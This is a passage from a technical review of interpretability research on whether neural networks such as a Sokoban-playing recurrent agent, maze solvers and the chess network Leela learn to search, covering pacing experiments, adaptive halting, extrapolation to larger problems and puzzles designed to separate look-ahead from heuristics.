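The gap in starting quality is large compared with the reported uncertainty of about 1.5 points on each figure, which means the agent paces when its decoded plan is a poor guide to what it will later do. The matching rules out the possibility that cycles just happen early, when all plans are poor. It doesn't rule out differences between levels, because a crowded or awkward board could produce both a poor plan and a cycle.

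The faster improvement during cycles is weaker evidence than it looks, because worse plans have more room to improve. A plan that scores 51% has 49 points left to gain, while one that scores 68% has 32. As a share of that remaining gap, the gain per step is about 2.0% during cycles and 1.9% outside them. These figures are consistent with every plan closing the same fraction of its remaining gap at each step, whether or not the agent is pacing. Matching steps by the plan's current quality, as well as by time, would show whether cycles have any further effect.

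On medium levels, the plan improved by 1.40 points per step during cycles and 0.84 outside them, but the two distributions overlapped. Taufeeque and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that some cycles are accidental. This can happen on the level with two equally good routes, where a single edit could decide the agent's path. Without the edit, the agent walks three steps along the right-hand route, comes back and takes the left-hand one. A count of repeated board states would include this cycle, although the agent has nothing difficult to work out.

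### Replacing the circles

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the time or the movement mattered. Just before the agent would have begun a cycle of *N* steps, they held it still for *N* thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed, for at least 30 steps, the same path it had taken after the cycle. Thirty steps is the median length of a solution in the training levels. In the *N* steps after a normal cycle, 98.8% of runs contained no further cycle, compared with 82.4% after the substituted thinking steps.

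Forcing six thinking steps at the start of a level also removed about 75% of the cycles that would have started in the first five steps, compared with about 60% for the smaller DRC(1,1). The researchers attribute the difference to a larger share of accidental cycles in the weaker agent.

These results are good evidence that most circles serve as waiting time, but much weaker evidence about what the network does with that time. A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box*, the team's blog post about the agent, asked whether the agent was planning or merely extracting more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would. In either case, thinking steps should substitute well for circles.

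In the second intervention, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new copies of the agent for 800 million steps with an added NOOP action, which let the agent stand still. Each move still carried a penalty of 0.1, while a NOOP carried a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, with three training runs at each value. As the NOOP penalty decreased, the agents used more NOOPs, while the total number of steps spent on cycles and NOOPs stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. The agents had shifted from stalling by walking in circles to stalling by standing still, as the team had predicted.

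The constant total is less surprising once discounting is included. In the tiny level, halving the NOOP penalty lowers the full loss from a wasted step only from 0.34 to 0.29. This gives the agent a small reason to wait more, but a clear reason to wait with NOOPs instead of moving in circles. Any agent that waits should make this switch, whatever its reason for waiting. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence against aimless wandering, but little evidence about whether the agent responds to the state of its plan.

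Meanwhile, the solve rate on medium levels fell from 70% to 60%. That is a third more failures, though Taufeeque and colleagues describe the performance as similar. The fall also fits poorly with their hypothesis, since a smaller penalty for thinking time should help an agent that uses the time to improve its plans. One possible reason for the fall is that the smaller NOOP penalty also reduces the total penalty for failing. An agent that sits out a lost level is penalized half as much at 0.05 per NOOP as at 0.1, so it has less to gain from avoiding the loss.

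Once a level becomes unsolvable, the agent circles until time runs out, so counting every cycle would make the totals depend largely on the time limit. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore excluded cycles that began after the last time a box reached a target. This may still include some cycles from unsolvable positions, because an agent can push a box into a corner, circle for a while, and then put a different box on a target. It would be cleaner to exclude every cycle after the position becomes unsolvable, which a solver such as A\* could determine.

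### A rule for when to wait

Pacing could come from a heuristic that never evaluates a plan, such as "wait a few steps at the start if the board looks hard". The heuristic needs the condition about hard boards because waiting at the start of every level would produce circles on nearly all of them. It accounts for the poor plans at the start of cycles, since hard boards yield poor plans. It also explains why thinking steps reduce pacing, if the network's memory keeps a rough count of ticks and the rule stops applying after enough of them.

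*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in much smaller networks, which copy a sequence a stated number of times and then stop. The sequences all had the same length, so a network could track both its place in the sequence and the number of copies left, or it could count down the remaining steps, and the experiments couldn't show which. The paper proposes fixing this by varying the length independently of the number of copies.

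In Sokoban, the equivalent is to vary the quality of the plan independently of the board and the elapsed time. Researchers can do this because they already know how to edit the plan in a DRC's memory. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Change to the test | Waits at the start of hard-looking levels | Waits while the plan is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking steps on the real board first | Less pacing | Less pacing |
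| The same number of ticks on an unrelated board first | Less pacing | As much pacing as before |
| A correct plan written into memory at the start | As much pacing as before | Little or no pacing |
| A good plan damaged halfway through a level | No new pacing | New pacing |

Taufeeque and colleagues ran the experiment in the first row, where the predictions agree. The experiments in the last two rows would be the most informative, though an edit could also make the agent wander by putting its memory into an unfamiliar state. A control edit of the same size that leaves the decoded plan unchanged would test for this.

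Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect whether the agent was currently in a cycle, and it scored an F1 of 31.0%. Always answering "yes" scored 12.8%, which implies that about 7% of the steps belonged to cycles. The researchers concluded that the network doesn't represent whether it is pacing. This is slight evidence against a dedicated waiting routine, because a routine that starts and stops a period of waiting would probably be easier to detect, while an agent that circles because no push is ready yet doesn't need to represent that it is circling. But a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

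The agent also does not always wait long enough. With six forced thinking steps, it solved 6.87% of medium levels that it otherwise failed and failed 2.23% that it otherwise solved. This need not mean that it misjudged its plans, because the forced steps did not incur the step penalty that applies when it chooses to wait. According to the blog post, solving fewer levels more quickly can earn more reward under that penalty.

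### Networks that learn when to stop

Researchers can make the decision to continue thinking easier to study by giving it a component of its own. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a halting unit that outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each repeated update on the same input. The network stops when these numbers add up to 0.99, and its output is an average of the intermediate results weighted by them. To prevent it from running for as long as possible, training minimises

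$$\hat{L} = L + \tau P,$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $P$ measures the computation used and $\tau$ sets its price. In Sokoban, the step penalty and the discount together do the job of $\tau$.

On one of Graves's tasks, the network had to say whether a list of up to 64 non-zero entries contained an odd number of ones. Without the halting unit, it was wrong almost 40% of the time. With the unit and a time penalty $\tau$ of 0.03 or less, the mean error was below 5%. The successful networks used computation roughly in proportion to the number of entries, but when $\tau$ was too high, the network used about the same amount on easy and hard lists. Likewise, an agent that doesn't take longer on harder problems may only be facing too high a time penalty.

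Graves also trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. The networks computed for longer at spaces and punctuation, but not during random ID numbers, where their predictions were highly uncertain and extra computation could not help. An efficient agent should stall where thinking is likely to improve its choice, which is not always where it is most uncertain. In Sokoban, for example, it should not stall in a locked level, which can no longer be solved, even if its plan is bad.

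A halting unit can also be unnecessary. In *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) replaced the unit with a fixed number of repeats for every input and got equal performance on the odd-or-even task and on addition. With two repeats, their network learned the odd-or-even task in 22,000 training steps, against 53,000 for the fastest network with a halting unit. The benefit came from more computation, not from choosing when to use it. A comparable test for the Sokoban agent would block its circles and spread the same average number of thinking steps evenly over all levels. If the agent still solved as many levels, then choosing when to pace would not improve its performance.

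Newer studies of adaptive halting report mixed results. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), adaptive networks matched or beat a fixed three-step baseline, sometimes with fewer steps. The puzzle-solving network in *Less is More* (2025) uses its halting component only to save time in training. It averages fewer than two steps on hard Sudoku puzzles during training but runs all 16 steps when tested. *RecurTrace* (2026) reports that learned halting can collapse to a single pass, so its network must make at least two. On a set of mathematics questions, the network stopped at that minimum 97.3% of the time and averaged only 0.06 more passes on hard questions than on easy ones. Even so, learned halting added 53 correct answers to the 1,313 that the network got with two passes alone.

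Even when a network takes longer to halt on harder problems, it may be responding to a surface feature. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) compares halting time with difficulty on 42,023 Sudoku boards for two networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. In the more responsive network, halting time had a correlation of 0.365 with the number of times a conventional solver had to backtrack, which measures the work of searching, and 0.356 with the number of blank cells, which can be counted without searching. These correlations are too similar to tell which of the two the network responds to.

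*Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023) adds a halting unit to a convolutional recurrent network similar to the DRC. After each update, the unit computes a halting score from the network's entire memory grid. Researchers could add the same unit to a Sokoban agent, record the score at every tick, and check whether it changes when they edit the agent's plan.

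Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, studied how agents that definitely search choose their thinking time. Their agents play real-time games using Monte Carlo tree search, and a small separate network, the gate, decides how long to search while the game continues. The gate outperformed every fixed search length, scoring 2,370 against 2,149 in Pac-Man and 45.6 against 27.6 in Tetris. In Tetris it chose the shortest search almost only on near-empty boards and longer ones on crowded boards. In Pac-Man it searched longest when the nearest ghost was far away and delay was safest.

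The gate makes its choice in a single pass, using the board, the planner's internal features and the planner's estimate of the position's value. It doesn't compare possible futures, so it is a heuristic in the sense used here, although it controls an agent that searches. Even if the Sokoban agent's pacing follows a learned rule about hard-looking boards, the agent could still be searching while it paces.

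## Does the skill carry over to larger and harder problems?

Researchers can also train a network on small or easy problems and test it on larger or harder ones. They call success on the harder problems extrapolation. A search program that solves a 10 × 10 board can also solve a 40 × 40 board, given enough time, but a network that relies on stored answers, or on rules fitted to small boards, should fail on the larger board.

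Success on larger problems rules out stored answers as the explanation, but not a heuristic that works at any size. Failure rules out even less, because a network that searches well on small boards may be unable to accept a large one or to carry information across it.

Extrapolation is more demanding than ordinary generalisation, where the test problems are new but come from the same source as the training problems. Guez and colleagues measured ordinary generalisation by training Sokoban agents on only 10,000 levels and testing them on new ones. Success was 6.5 points lower on the new levels for the DRC(3,3) and 33.5 points lower for the much weaker DRC(1,1).

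### Ways to make a problem harder

"Larger" and "harder" cover several separate changes. A researcher could make each of them to the tiny Sokoban level and leave the others out:

| What grows | Change to the tiny level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grid size | Thicken the outer wall until the board is 40 × 40 | The same eleven moves still solve it |
| Number of objects | Add a third box and target in a side room | One more box to push, but the trap is unchanged |
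| Solution length | Add $k$ squares to the corridor between the boxes | The solution takes $11 + 2k$ moves, with the same single trap |
| Branching | Turn the walls at the upper right into floor | The near box can also move right, so there are more plans to compare |
| Structure | Add a box that has to leave its target to let another pass | The rule about blocked entrances no longer helps |

A longer solution adds to a search program's work mainly when there are choices along the way. A forty-move route with no choices allows only one plan, so a network can handle very long solutions of this kind without ever comparing two plans.

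*DART* (2026), a paper on training recurrent networks to learn algorithms, adds another way to make problems harder, which is to give less information in the problem statement. For example, a Sudoku with fewer printed digits has the same size grid, but many more ways of filling it look possible at the start. *DART* identifies the severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions as a key obstacle to transfer from easy problems to hard ones.

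Other test sets don't use any of these axes. In them, a hard problem is one that a particular solver, human or machine, failed to solve.

### Sokoban with more boxes and harder layouts

Guez and colleagues kept the board the same size but increased the number of boxes from four to seven. The DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5% and the DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5%. In the same test, the performance of the agent from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* fell by 34%.

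On an open 8 × 8 area there are about 635,000 ways to place four identical boxes and 621 million ways to place seven, roughly a thousand times as many, so stored answers can't explain a loss of only 3.5%. But a rule that deals with one box at a time, such as "push this box towards a free target and keep it out of corners", applies equally well to four boxes or seven. Such a rule should fail more often when boxes obstruct each other, but the results don't show how often this happened.

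The ranking of the agents also makes it harder to treat extrapolation as a sign of search. The imagination-augmented agent uses forward simulation by design, so it is the only one of the three that certainly predicts the results of its moves, yet its performance dropped the most. It was also a weaker player from the start. The DRC(1,1) dropped more than the DRC(3,3) and had a larger gap in ordinary generalisation. Both agents' larger drops could reflect how well each network learned the game in general.

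Guez and colleagues made the levels harder by filtering them, while keeping the size and number of boxes fixed. To build the medium set, they trained a DRC(1,1) whose memory they reset at every step, so that it had one tick to choose each move. It solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept those that it failed ten times in a row. Because a small network can't solve these levels with one tick per move, the medium set is better for ruling out shallow heuristics than levels with extra boxes.

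Performance drops far more on medium levels than it does when boxes are added. The DRC(3,3) trained by Taufeeque and colleagues has a success rate about 23 percentage points lower on medium levels than on unfiltered ones, and their ResNet's falls from 97.9% to 59.4%. The DRC(3,3) of Guez and colleagues loses only a few per cent with three extra boxes, though the two groups' networks come from different training runs.

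The medium set consists of levels that a small memoryless network failed to solve, but the ResNet, a larger memoryless network, solved 59.4% of them. It may just have learned a better set of rules, so solving these levels doesn't prove that a network has learned to search.

For the hard set, Guez and colleagues filtered again, using a DRC(3,3) trained on a mixture of easy and medium levels. A DRC(9,1) that they trained on medium levels solved 80% of the hard ones in less than 48 minutes. Levin Tree Search, a conventional search program that they guided with a DRC(1,1), solved 94% but took ten hours. The DRC(9,1) could be doing a rougher search, or it could have learned very good rules.

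### Larger Sokoban boards

A DRC can't play on a larger board without modification, because its final layers take the memory grid as a flat list of 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 numbers, with separate weights for each. A 13 × 17 board would produce 7,072 numbers, and the network has no weights for the extra 3,872. A DRC that searches and one that follows rules would both fail this way, so the failure isn't evidence for or against search.

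The rest of the network has no such limit, because its recurrent layers apply the same small filters at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the final layers with probes. Each probe reads, at every square, whether the network's next action will be up, down, left or right. To get one action for the whole board, they combined the average reading, the highest reading and the share of squares with a positive reading. They fitted the few weights this required on 3,000 normal-size levels to match the original output as closely as possible.

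The match was imperfect, with 77.9% accuracy on medium levels. If every mismatch ruined the attempt, the chance of completing a 30-move solution would be $0.779^{30}$, or less than one in a thousand. Most mismatches must therefore be harmless, such as taking an equally short route to the same box. Others are probably harmful and lower the score for reasons unrelated to how the network plans.

They ran this modified agent on the public collection of 23 level sets, allowing 1,000 steps per level instead of 120. It solved:

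- 221 of 486 levels (45%) that fitted within the original 10 × 10 size
- 38 of 203 levels (19%) with one side longer than 10
- 64 of 484 levels (13%) with both sides longer than 10

The largest boards the network solved were 18 × 21 and 14 × 27, each nearly four times the area of a training level. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that much of the network's planning ability lies in its recurrent layers and carries over to larger boards without retraining.

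However, the agent also failed more than half of the levels that were no larger than the ones it trained on. Size is only one way in which these levels differ from the training set. The results for individual sets, without thinking steps, make this clearer:

| Level set | Levels with both sides over 10 | Solved, whole set | Solved, both sides over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitri & Yorick | 0 of 61 | 86.9% | – |
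| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 19 of 60 | 85.0% | 73.7% |
| Simple sokoban | 51 of 61 | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| Microcosmos | 0 of 40 | 5.0% | – |
| Nabokosmos | 0 of 40 | 0.0% | – |

The agent did far better on the large boards of Sokoban Jr. 1 than on the small boards of Microcosmos. The designer of Dimitri & Yorick made its levels for children, and Taufeeque and colleagues report that scores were higher on sets people consider easier. The drop from 45% to 13% is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of size, because larger levels can also have more boxes, longer solutions and subtler traps.

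### A network that runs out of range

To test the effect of length alone, Taufeeque and colleagues built levels in which the agent must push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of zig-zag lanes. Researchers can make the levels any size by adding and lengthening lanes. The route is long but hardly branches, so a search program would solve these levels easily. The agent solved levels up to 15 × 15, with five lanes, but failed from 16 × 16 onwards with any number of thinking steps. On the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the path.

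In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the failure on large boards to fading activations, so it may not be strong evidence against a general procedure. The network marks a planned route by raising activations along it, square by square. On large boards, these activations faded as the route grew, and the plan died out beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training on 10 × 10 boards had made the weights only as strong as those boards required.

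A simple model shows why the cut-off is sharp. Suppose that each new square of the route receives $\lambda$ times the activation of the square before it, and that the researcher multiplies the relevant weights by $s$. After $k$ squares the activation is

$$a_k = (s\lambda)^k.$$

Suppose that $\lambda = 0.8$ and that the network ignores any activation below 0.05 (both numbers are invented). With the original weights, $s = 1$, the route reaches 13 squares. With $s = 1.2$, each square keeps 0.96 of the activation, and the route reaches 73 squares. With $s = 1.4$, the factor is 1.12, so the activation grows at every square, and errors grow along with the plan.

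The researchers did much the same to the real network, scaling up the weights that update and maintain its recurrent memory. With these weights multiplied by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. It also solved versions up to 40 × 40 of a level where the most natural route hits a wall and the network has to switch to another. Without scaling, it had solved that level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30.

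The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor at which the network solved the 40 × 40 board, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop on that board, with its activations changing chaotically. The appendix is more detailed, and its account fits the simple model above.

Multiplying weights by a constant doesn't teach a network a new procedure, so the network already had the procedure for finding long routes, and its failure at 16 × 16 came from its numerical range. This is a clear case of failed extrapolation giving the wrong impression of what a network has learned. The evidence from the repair is narrower than the evidence of the failure, because the researchers tried several ways of scaling and demonstrated the best on two hand-made families of levels. The scaled network still fails in the same way on much larger boards.

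### Mazes and strings of bits

Mazes allow much greater jumps in size, because the network marks each pixel in a picture of the maze as on or off the shortest route instead of having to play. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks on 50,000 mazes of size 9 × 9 and tested them on 10,000 of size 13 × 13. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the labelled path exactly. The recurrent networks repeat one block of four layers, so the researchers could increase the number of repeats after training. The feed-forward networks have different weights in each block and a fixed depth.

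At a depth of 44 layers, the recurrent networks solved 29.7% of the larger mazes and the feed-forward ones solved 22.5%. Extra repeats helped more. Networks trained with 20 repeats solved about half of the larger mazes, and the same networks solved more than 70% with five more repeats.

This gain could arise partly because information travels further with more repeats, since each layer passes it only between neighbouring pixels. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked this on a different task by making feed-forward networks deep enough to cover as much of the input as a recurrent network does after 16 repeats. The feed-forward networks still did much worse, which suggests that the recurrent networks had learned a step that helps when repeated.

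Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, extended the test much further. They made two changes to prevent overthinking. The first, called recall, feeds the original maze back into the network at every repeat, as a DRC does with its board. The second is a training method that runs the network for a random number of repeats, then rewards it for improving on whatever it has by that point. This discourages the network from learning steps that only work at, say, the fifth repeat.

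After training on 9 × 9 mazes with at most 30 repeats, these networks solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes on average. Without the change to training they solved 83%, and without recall they solved none. The full networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201, about 500 times the area of the training mazes. Their solutions to another 20 had one wrong pixel out of 166,464, and no solution had more than seven.

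The larger mazes needed far more computation. A 201 × 201 maze fills an image 408 pixels wide, and 30 repeats carry information about 150 pixels at most, so a network stopped after 30 repeats couldn't have connected the two sides, however good its method. Bansal and colleagues used 2,000 repeats for these mazes and 20,000 for an 801 × 801 example.

The size of the largest test problems also matters. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained networks with a loss that penalised longer running times. The networks solved more than 99% of the training mazes and 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes, but no 59 × 59 mazes. Testing only up to 33 × 33 would have suggested that the networks had learned a method for mazes of any size.

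Both groups also trained their networks on a task that involves no search. The input is a string of bits, and each output bit is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 otherwise. For the input 1, 0, 0, 1 the output is 1, 1, 1, 0. Each output bit can be found by copying the previous one and flipping it if the current input bit is 1, so there is never an alternative to consider. After training on 32-bit strings, the networks with both changes solved more than 97% of 512-bit strings, while the older design solved none. This task is a useful control because the networks extrapolated as dramatically as they did on mazes, and search can't be the explanation here.

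### Solving a maze without comparing routes

A rule almost as simple solves the mazes. Schwarzschild and colleagues generated each maze by starting with a wall on every cell boundary, then moving from cell to cell and removing walls until they had visited every cell. A maze built this way has no loops, so the "shortest path" in the training labels is the only path between its two endpoints.

Take this small maze, where `S` is the start, `E` the end and `.` an open square:

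```
#######
#S..#.#
#.#.#.#
#.#...#
#.###.#
#...#E#
#######
```

A dead end is an open square, other than `S` or `E`, with only one open neighbour. The rule turns every dead end into a wall and repeats until none remain. The first round fills the top right corner and the last open square of the bottom row. This creates two new dead ends, and filling them in the second round finishes the branch on the right. The longer branch on the left shrinks by one square per round and disappears after the sixth. The nine squares that remain open are the route from `S` to `E`.

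```
#######
#S..###
###.###
###...#
#####.#
#####E#
#######
```

The rule is another form of local constraint propagation, which suits convolutional layers, and it never compares two routes. It works on a maze of any size if it runs for enough rounds to empty the longest dead-end branch. A network that had learned this rule would therefore extrapolate from 9 × 9 to 201 × 201 mazes and need more repeats for larger ones.

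Now open one more square in the original maze, the wall directly above the last open square of the bottom row:

```
#######
#S..#.#
#.#.#.#
#.#...#
#.#.#.#
#...#E#
#######
```

The left-hand branch now rejoins the main route and forms a loop, so there are two ways from `S` to `E`, one of eight moves along the top and one of twelve around the bottom. Dead-end filling removes the two squares of the right-hand branch and then stops with both routes still marked, because every remaining square is an endpoint or has at least two open neighbours. To give the right answer, the network would have to compare the lengths of the routes, for example by spreading out from the start and recording how many steps it takes to reach each square.

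A single extra opening does more to separate these two methods than a 500-fold increase in area:

| Test maze | Dead-end filling | A method that compares routes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, no loops | Correct with enough rounds | Correct with enough rounds |
| Same size, one loop | Both routes left in | Correct |
| Larger, many loops | Tangle of routes left in | Correct with enough rounds |

The published observations fit dead-end filling reasonably well. In the example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, the network had marked two routes out of the start by its fourth repeat. It then lowered its confidence in the wrong squares until only the true path remained at the seventh. Bansal and colleagues moved the end of a solved maze two steps closer to the start, and their networks corrected the answer in very few repeats. Dead-end filling would need only two rounds, because the leftover path is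 a dead end two squares long.

The researchers also wiped the network's working activations after it had solved a maze, and it solved the maze again, as expected if it had learned a rule that starts from the maze itself. These results don't rule out other methods, because a network that worked outward from the start in all directions would also mark several routes early on and narrow them down later.

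### Passing on size and failing on structure

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested maze solvers from earlier work, including recurrent ones, on mazes that differed from the training set in more than size. Networks that could handle larger mazes failed when the mazes differed in other ways. Training on more diverse mazes fixed some of these failures but, to the researchers' surprise, did not improve extrapolation.

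They describe the result as goal misgeneralisation, in which a network performs competently in new situations but towards a different end from the one its designers intended. This can happen when a network is trained on loop-free mazes. In these mazes, "mark the shortest route" and "mark whatever survives dead-end filling" always give the same answer, so training can't favour either rule, and testing on larger loop-free mazes can't show which one the network learned.

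More varied training did not help with extrapolation, which suggests that handling unfamiliar structure and handling larger sizes are separate skills, so each needs its own test. The most informative design would vary them independently, for instance by testing at 9 × 9 and 59 × 59 with no loops, one loop and many loops. A network that handles loops at 9 × 9 but not at 59 × 59 probably has a problem with range, like the Sokoban agent on zig-zag levels. A network that fails on a single loop at 9 × 9 does not reliably choose between routes.

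Even the second conclusion needs a check, because a network that has learned to compare routes could in principle still fail on mazes with loops if it has never seen one. Training on small mazes with loops and testing on large ones with loops would rule out that explanation. Success on this test would be better evidence of search than any result on loop-free mazes, since dead-end filling could not explain it.

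### Harder chess puzzles

A chessboard always has 64 squares, so researchers need a measure of difficulty other than size. Schwarzschild and colleagues used puzzles from Lichess, where a puzzle's rating rises when players fail it and falls when they solve it. They trained networks on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested them on 100,000 rated above. The recurrent networks beat feed-forward ones and improved with extra iterations, but the gains were modest compared with those on mazes.

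Bansal and colleagues trained on the same easiest 600,000 puzzles. On the next 100,000 in order of difficulty, networks with recall and the new training method were 4% more accurate than networks without them. The older networks' accuracy fell substantially after about 70 repeats, while the improved networks' accuracy held steady.

The gains are small, and so is the increase in difficulty. The easiest test puzzles have almost the same rating as the hardest training puzzles, whereas the maze networks faced problems hundreds of times larger than any they had trained on. It is also unclear whether ratings are a good measure of difficulty for a network. People fail puzzles that need a long calculation, but they also fail when the winning move looks ugly or the pattern is rare. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may be a weak substitute for the amount of computation a puzzle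 requires.

They also published a network's confidence in each square at successive repeats for one puzzle. After 15 repeats, it gave weight to several destinations for one rook and to a queen move that gives check. It later settled on the rook, then on its destination. This looks like a player weighing candidate moves, but a network that gradually gathers evidence from patterns on the board would also narrow several plausible moves to one, without predicting what follows any of them.

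A better puzzle set for this purpose would have puzzles graded by the length of the principal variation, with the number of plausible first moves held fixed. That would separate depth from branching, which human ratings combine.

### Transformers that find paths in graphs

Graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, let researchers control size and path length exactly. In 2024 Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to find the next step towards a goal in a graph, and the transformers learned to do it when given a suitable mix of training examples. Their analysis indicated that the network works out which points can be reached from each point, doing this for all points at once, and that each layer extends these sets of reachable points. But the networks had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not solve the problem.

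This result is about learning on larger graphs rather than extrapolating to them. It still matters here because the procedure it describes considers many routes yet has a built-in limit. If each layer can at best join two stretches of path, the distance the network covers at most doubles with every layer. Six layers then cover at most $2^6 = 64$ steps, so the network can't find a goal 100 steps away, however well it searches nearby. Unlike the recurrent maze solvers, a transformer of this kind can't run extra repeats to search further.

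Path length and graph size also need separate tests. The goal may be two links from the start in a graph with thousands of points, but 99 links away in a chain of 100. A six-layer network that solved the large graph but failed on the chain would have too few layers for the longer path. If it solved long chains but failed on short paths with many false branches, it would more likely be following links without working out where each one leads.

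## Puzzles where the obvious move is wrong

Larger problems distinguish search from a heuristic only if the heuristic fails as problems grow. Researchers can instead pick a heuristic, build or select positions where its first move differs from the one found by looking ahead, and record which move the network plays. If the network plays the heuristic's move, it probably relies on that heuristic or a similar one. Playing the other move shows that it doesn't rely on that heuristic alone, but it may be using a better heuristic.

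### A Sokoban level and a chess sacrifice

The rule "push the nearest box onto the nearest free target" loses this level on the first move:

```
#######
# $.  #
#  $ .#
#  @  #
#######
```

The box above the player is one push from the upper target and two from the target on the right, so a player following the rule pushes it up. Both boxes then stand side by side against the top wall, where boxes can only slide left or right, and each blocks the other. The right-hand target will stay empty.

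A player who looks ahead sees that the box already against the wall can reach only the upper target, so the other box has to go to the right. The player walks left and up, pushes that other box right twice, walks three steps left and one up, and pushes the remaining box right onto the upper target. This takes nine moves.

One rule that helps here is "never put a box beside another box against a wall unless both are then on targets". The rule about blocked entrances from the first Sokoban example doesn't help, because neither target is a way through to anything.

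A network might also start correctly by accident, for instance because it tends to walk before it pushes. To catch this, we can move the left-hand box down one square and wall off the top left corner:

```
#######
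## .  #
# $$ .#
#  @  #
#######
```

Now pushing up is the best first move. The player then walks round to the other box and pushes it right three times, finishing in eight moves. Any solution that starts by walking left takes at least ten, because the player has to come back for that push. Together, the two levels separate three of these four players:

| Player | Altered rule needed? | First move, original level | First move, control level |
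|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-box rule | No | Push up (loses) | Push up (best) |
| Habit of walking before pushing | No | Walk left (best) | Walk left (slower) |
| Nearest-box rule plus the wall rule | Yes | Walk left (best) | Push up (best) |
| Look-ahead | No | Walk left (best) | Push up (best) |

No result on these two levels can separate the last two players.

Sacrifices play the same role in chess, because giving up a piece looks bad until the player considers what follows. The position below is a simplified version of the main example from Jenner and colleagues. Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's (K king, R rook, B bishop, N knight, P pawn). It is White's turn.

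```
   a b c d e f g h
8  r . . . . . . k
7  . . . n . . p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . N . . .
4  . . B R . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . K .
```

A player following the heuristic "capture an undefended piece" would take the black knight on d7, leaving White well ahead. But by looking ahead, White can find a forced checkmate. White moves the knight from e5 to g6, giving check. Black's king can't move to g8 because the bishop on c4 guards it, so Black has to take the knight with the pawn on h7, which was shielding the king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate, since the king has no safe square and Black can't capture the rook or block the check.

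Adding a black pawn on g5 ruins the sacrifice, because that pawn can take the rook on h4. White would lose a knight and a rook for nothing. The heuristic and look-ahead now both lead to the same move, taking the knight on d7, so this second position can serve as the control.

### How Jenner and colleagues selected their puzzles

Jenner and colleagues needed thousands of positions, so they selected them automatically. They started from 900,000 puzzles on Lichess, each at least three moves long if we count each player's turn as one move. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

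- A much weaker network, Little Demon 2, gave none of the solver's moves a probability above 10%.
- Leela gave every one of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, so the reply was obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles, or one in forty, remained. Little Demon 2 is a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters. Jenner and colleagues preferred it to Lichess's difficulty ratings because the ratings reflect what people find hard.

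Jenner explained these choices in an interview, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024). If the opponent had two good replies, the right follow-up would depend on which one they chose, so the researchers wouldn't know which future move to look for inside the network.

The weak network also helped choose the altered positions for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program made a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn (such as the one on g5), removing a pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. It then filtered them in three steps. First, the change had to push Leela's probability for the original best move below 10%. Second, it could not lower the weak network's log odds for that move by more than 0.2, equivalent to a drop in probability from 10% to about 8.3%. This excluded obvious changes, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece lands. Third,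 the change could not make the position much better for the player, since the original move might then look worse only because a better one had appeared.

From the remaining candidates, the program picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. Likewise, a player who just takes undefended pieces in the simplified position makes the same move with or without the pawn on g5.

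### What the filters leave in

Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as Little Demon 2, so a puzzle that only Leela solves may require look-ahead, or just a pattern that the smaller network lacked the capacity to learn. The smaller network's output barely changes when the position is altered, but this is also weak evidence that the puzzle requires look-ahead. That network already gave the winning move a low probability, and a network that had learned more patterns might well have responded to the change. In his own account of the project, Jenner describes the method as a way to study whatever makes the large network outperform the small one, which is safer than describing the puzzles as "positions that require look-ahead".

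Jenner and colleagues set the filter's thresholds by looking at puzzles, without tuning them on results from inside the network. However, Jenner recounts that their results before they added the filter were noisy and often small, and became cleaner as soon as they discarded the puzzles a weaker network could solve. This is a reasonable way to find a phenomenon, but the strength of the effect on the filtered set is then weak evidence of its strength elsewhere. Jenner adds that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, though he calls this evidence anecdotal.

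The filter also changed the kind of puzzle in the set. In 47% of the original puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. After filtering, the share was 83%. A puzzle of this kind was therefore about 5.5 times as likely to survive as any other:

$$\frac{0.83/0.47}{0.17/0.53} \approx 5.5.$$

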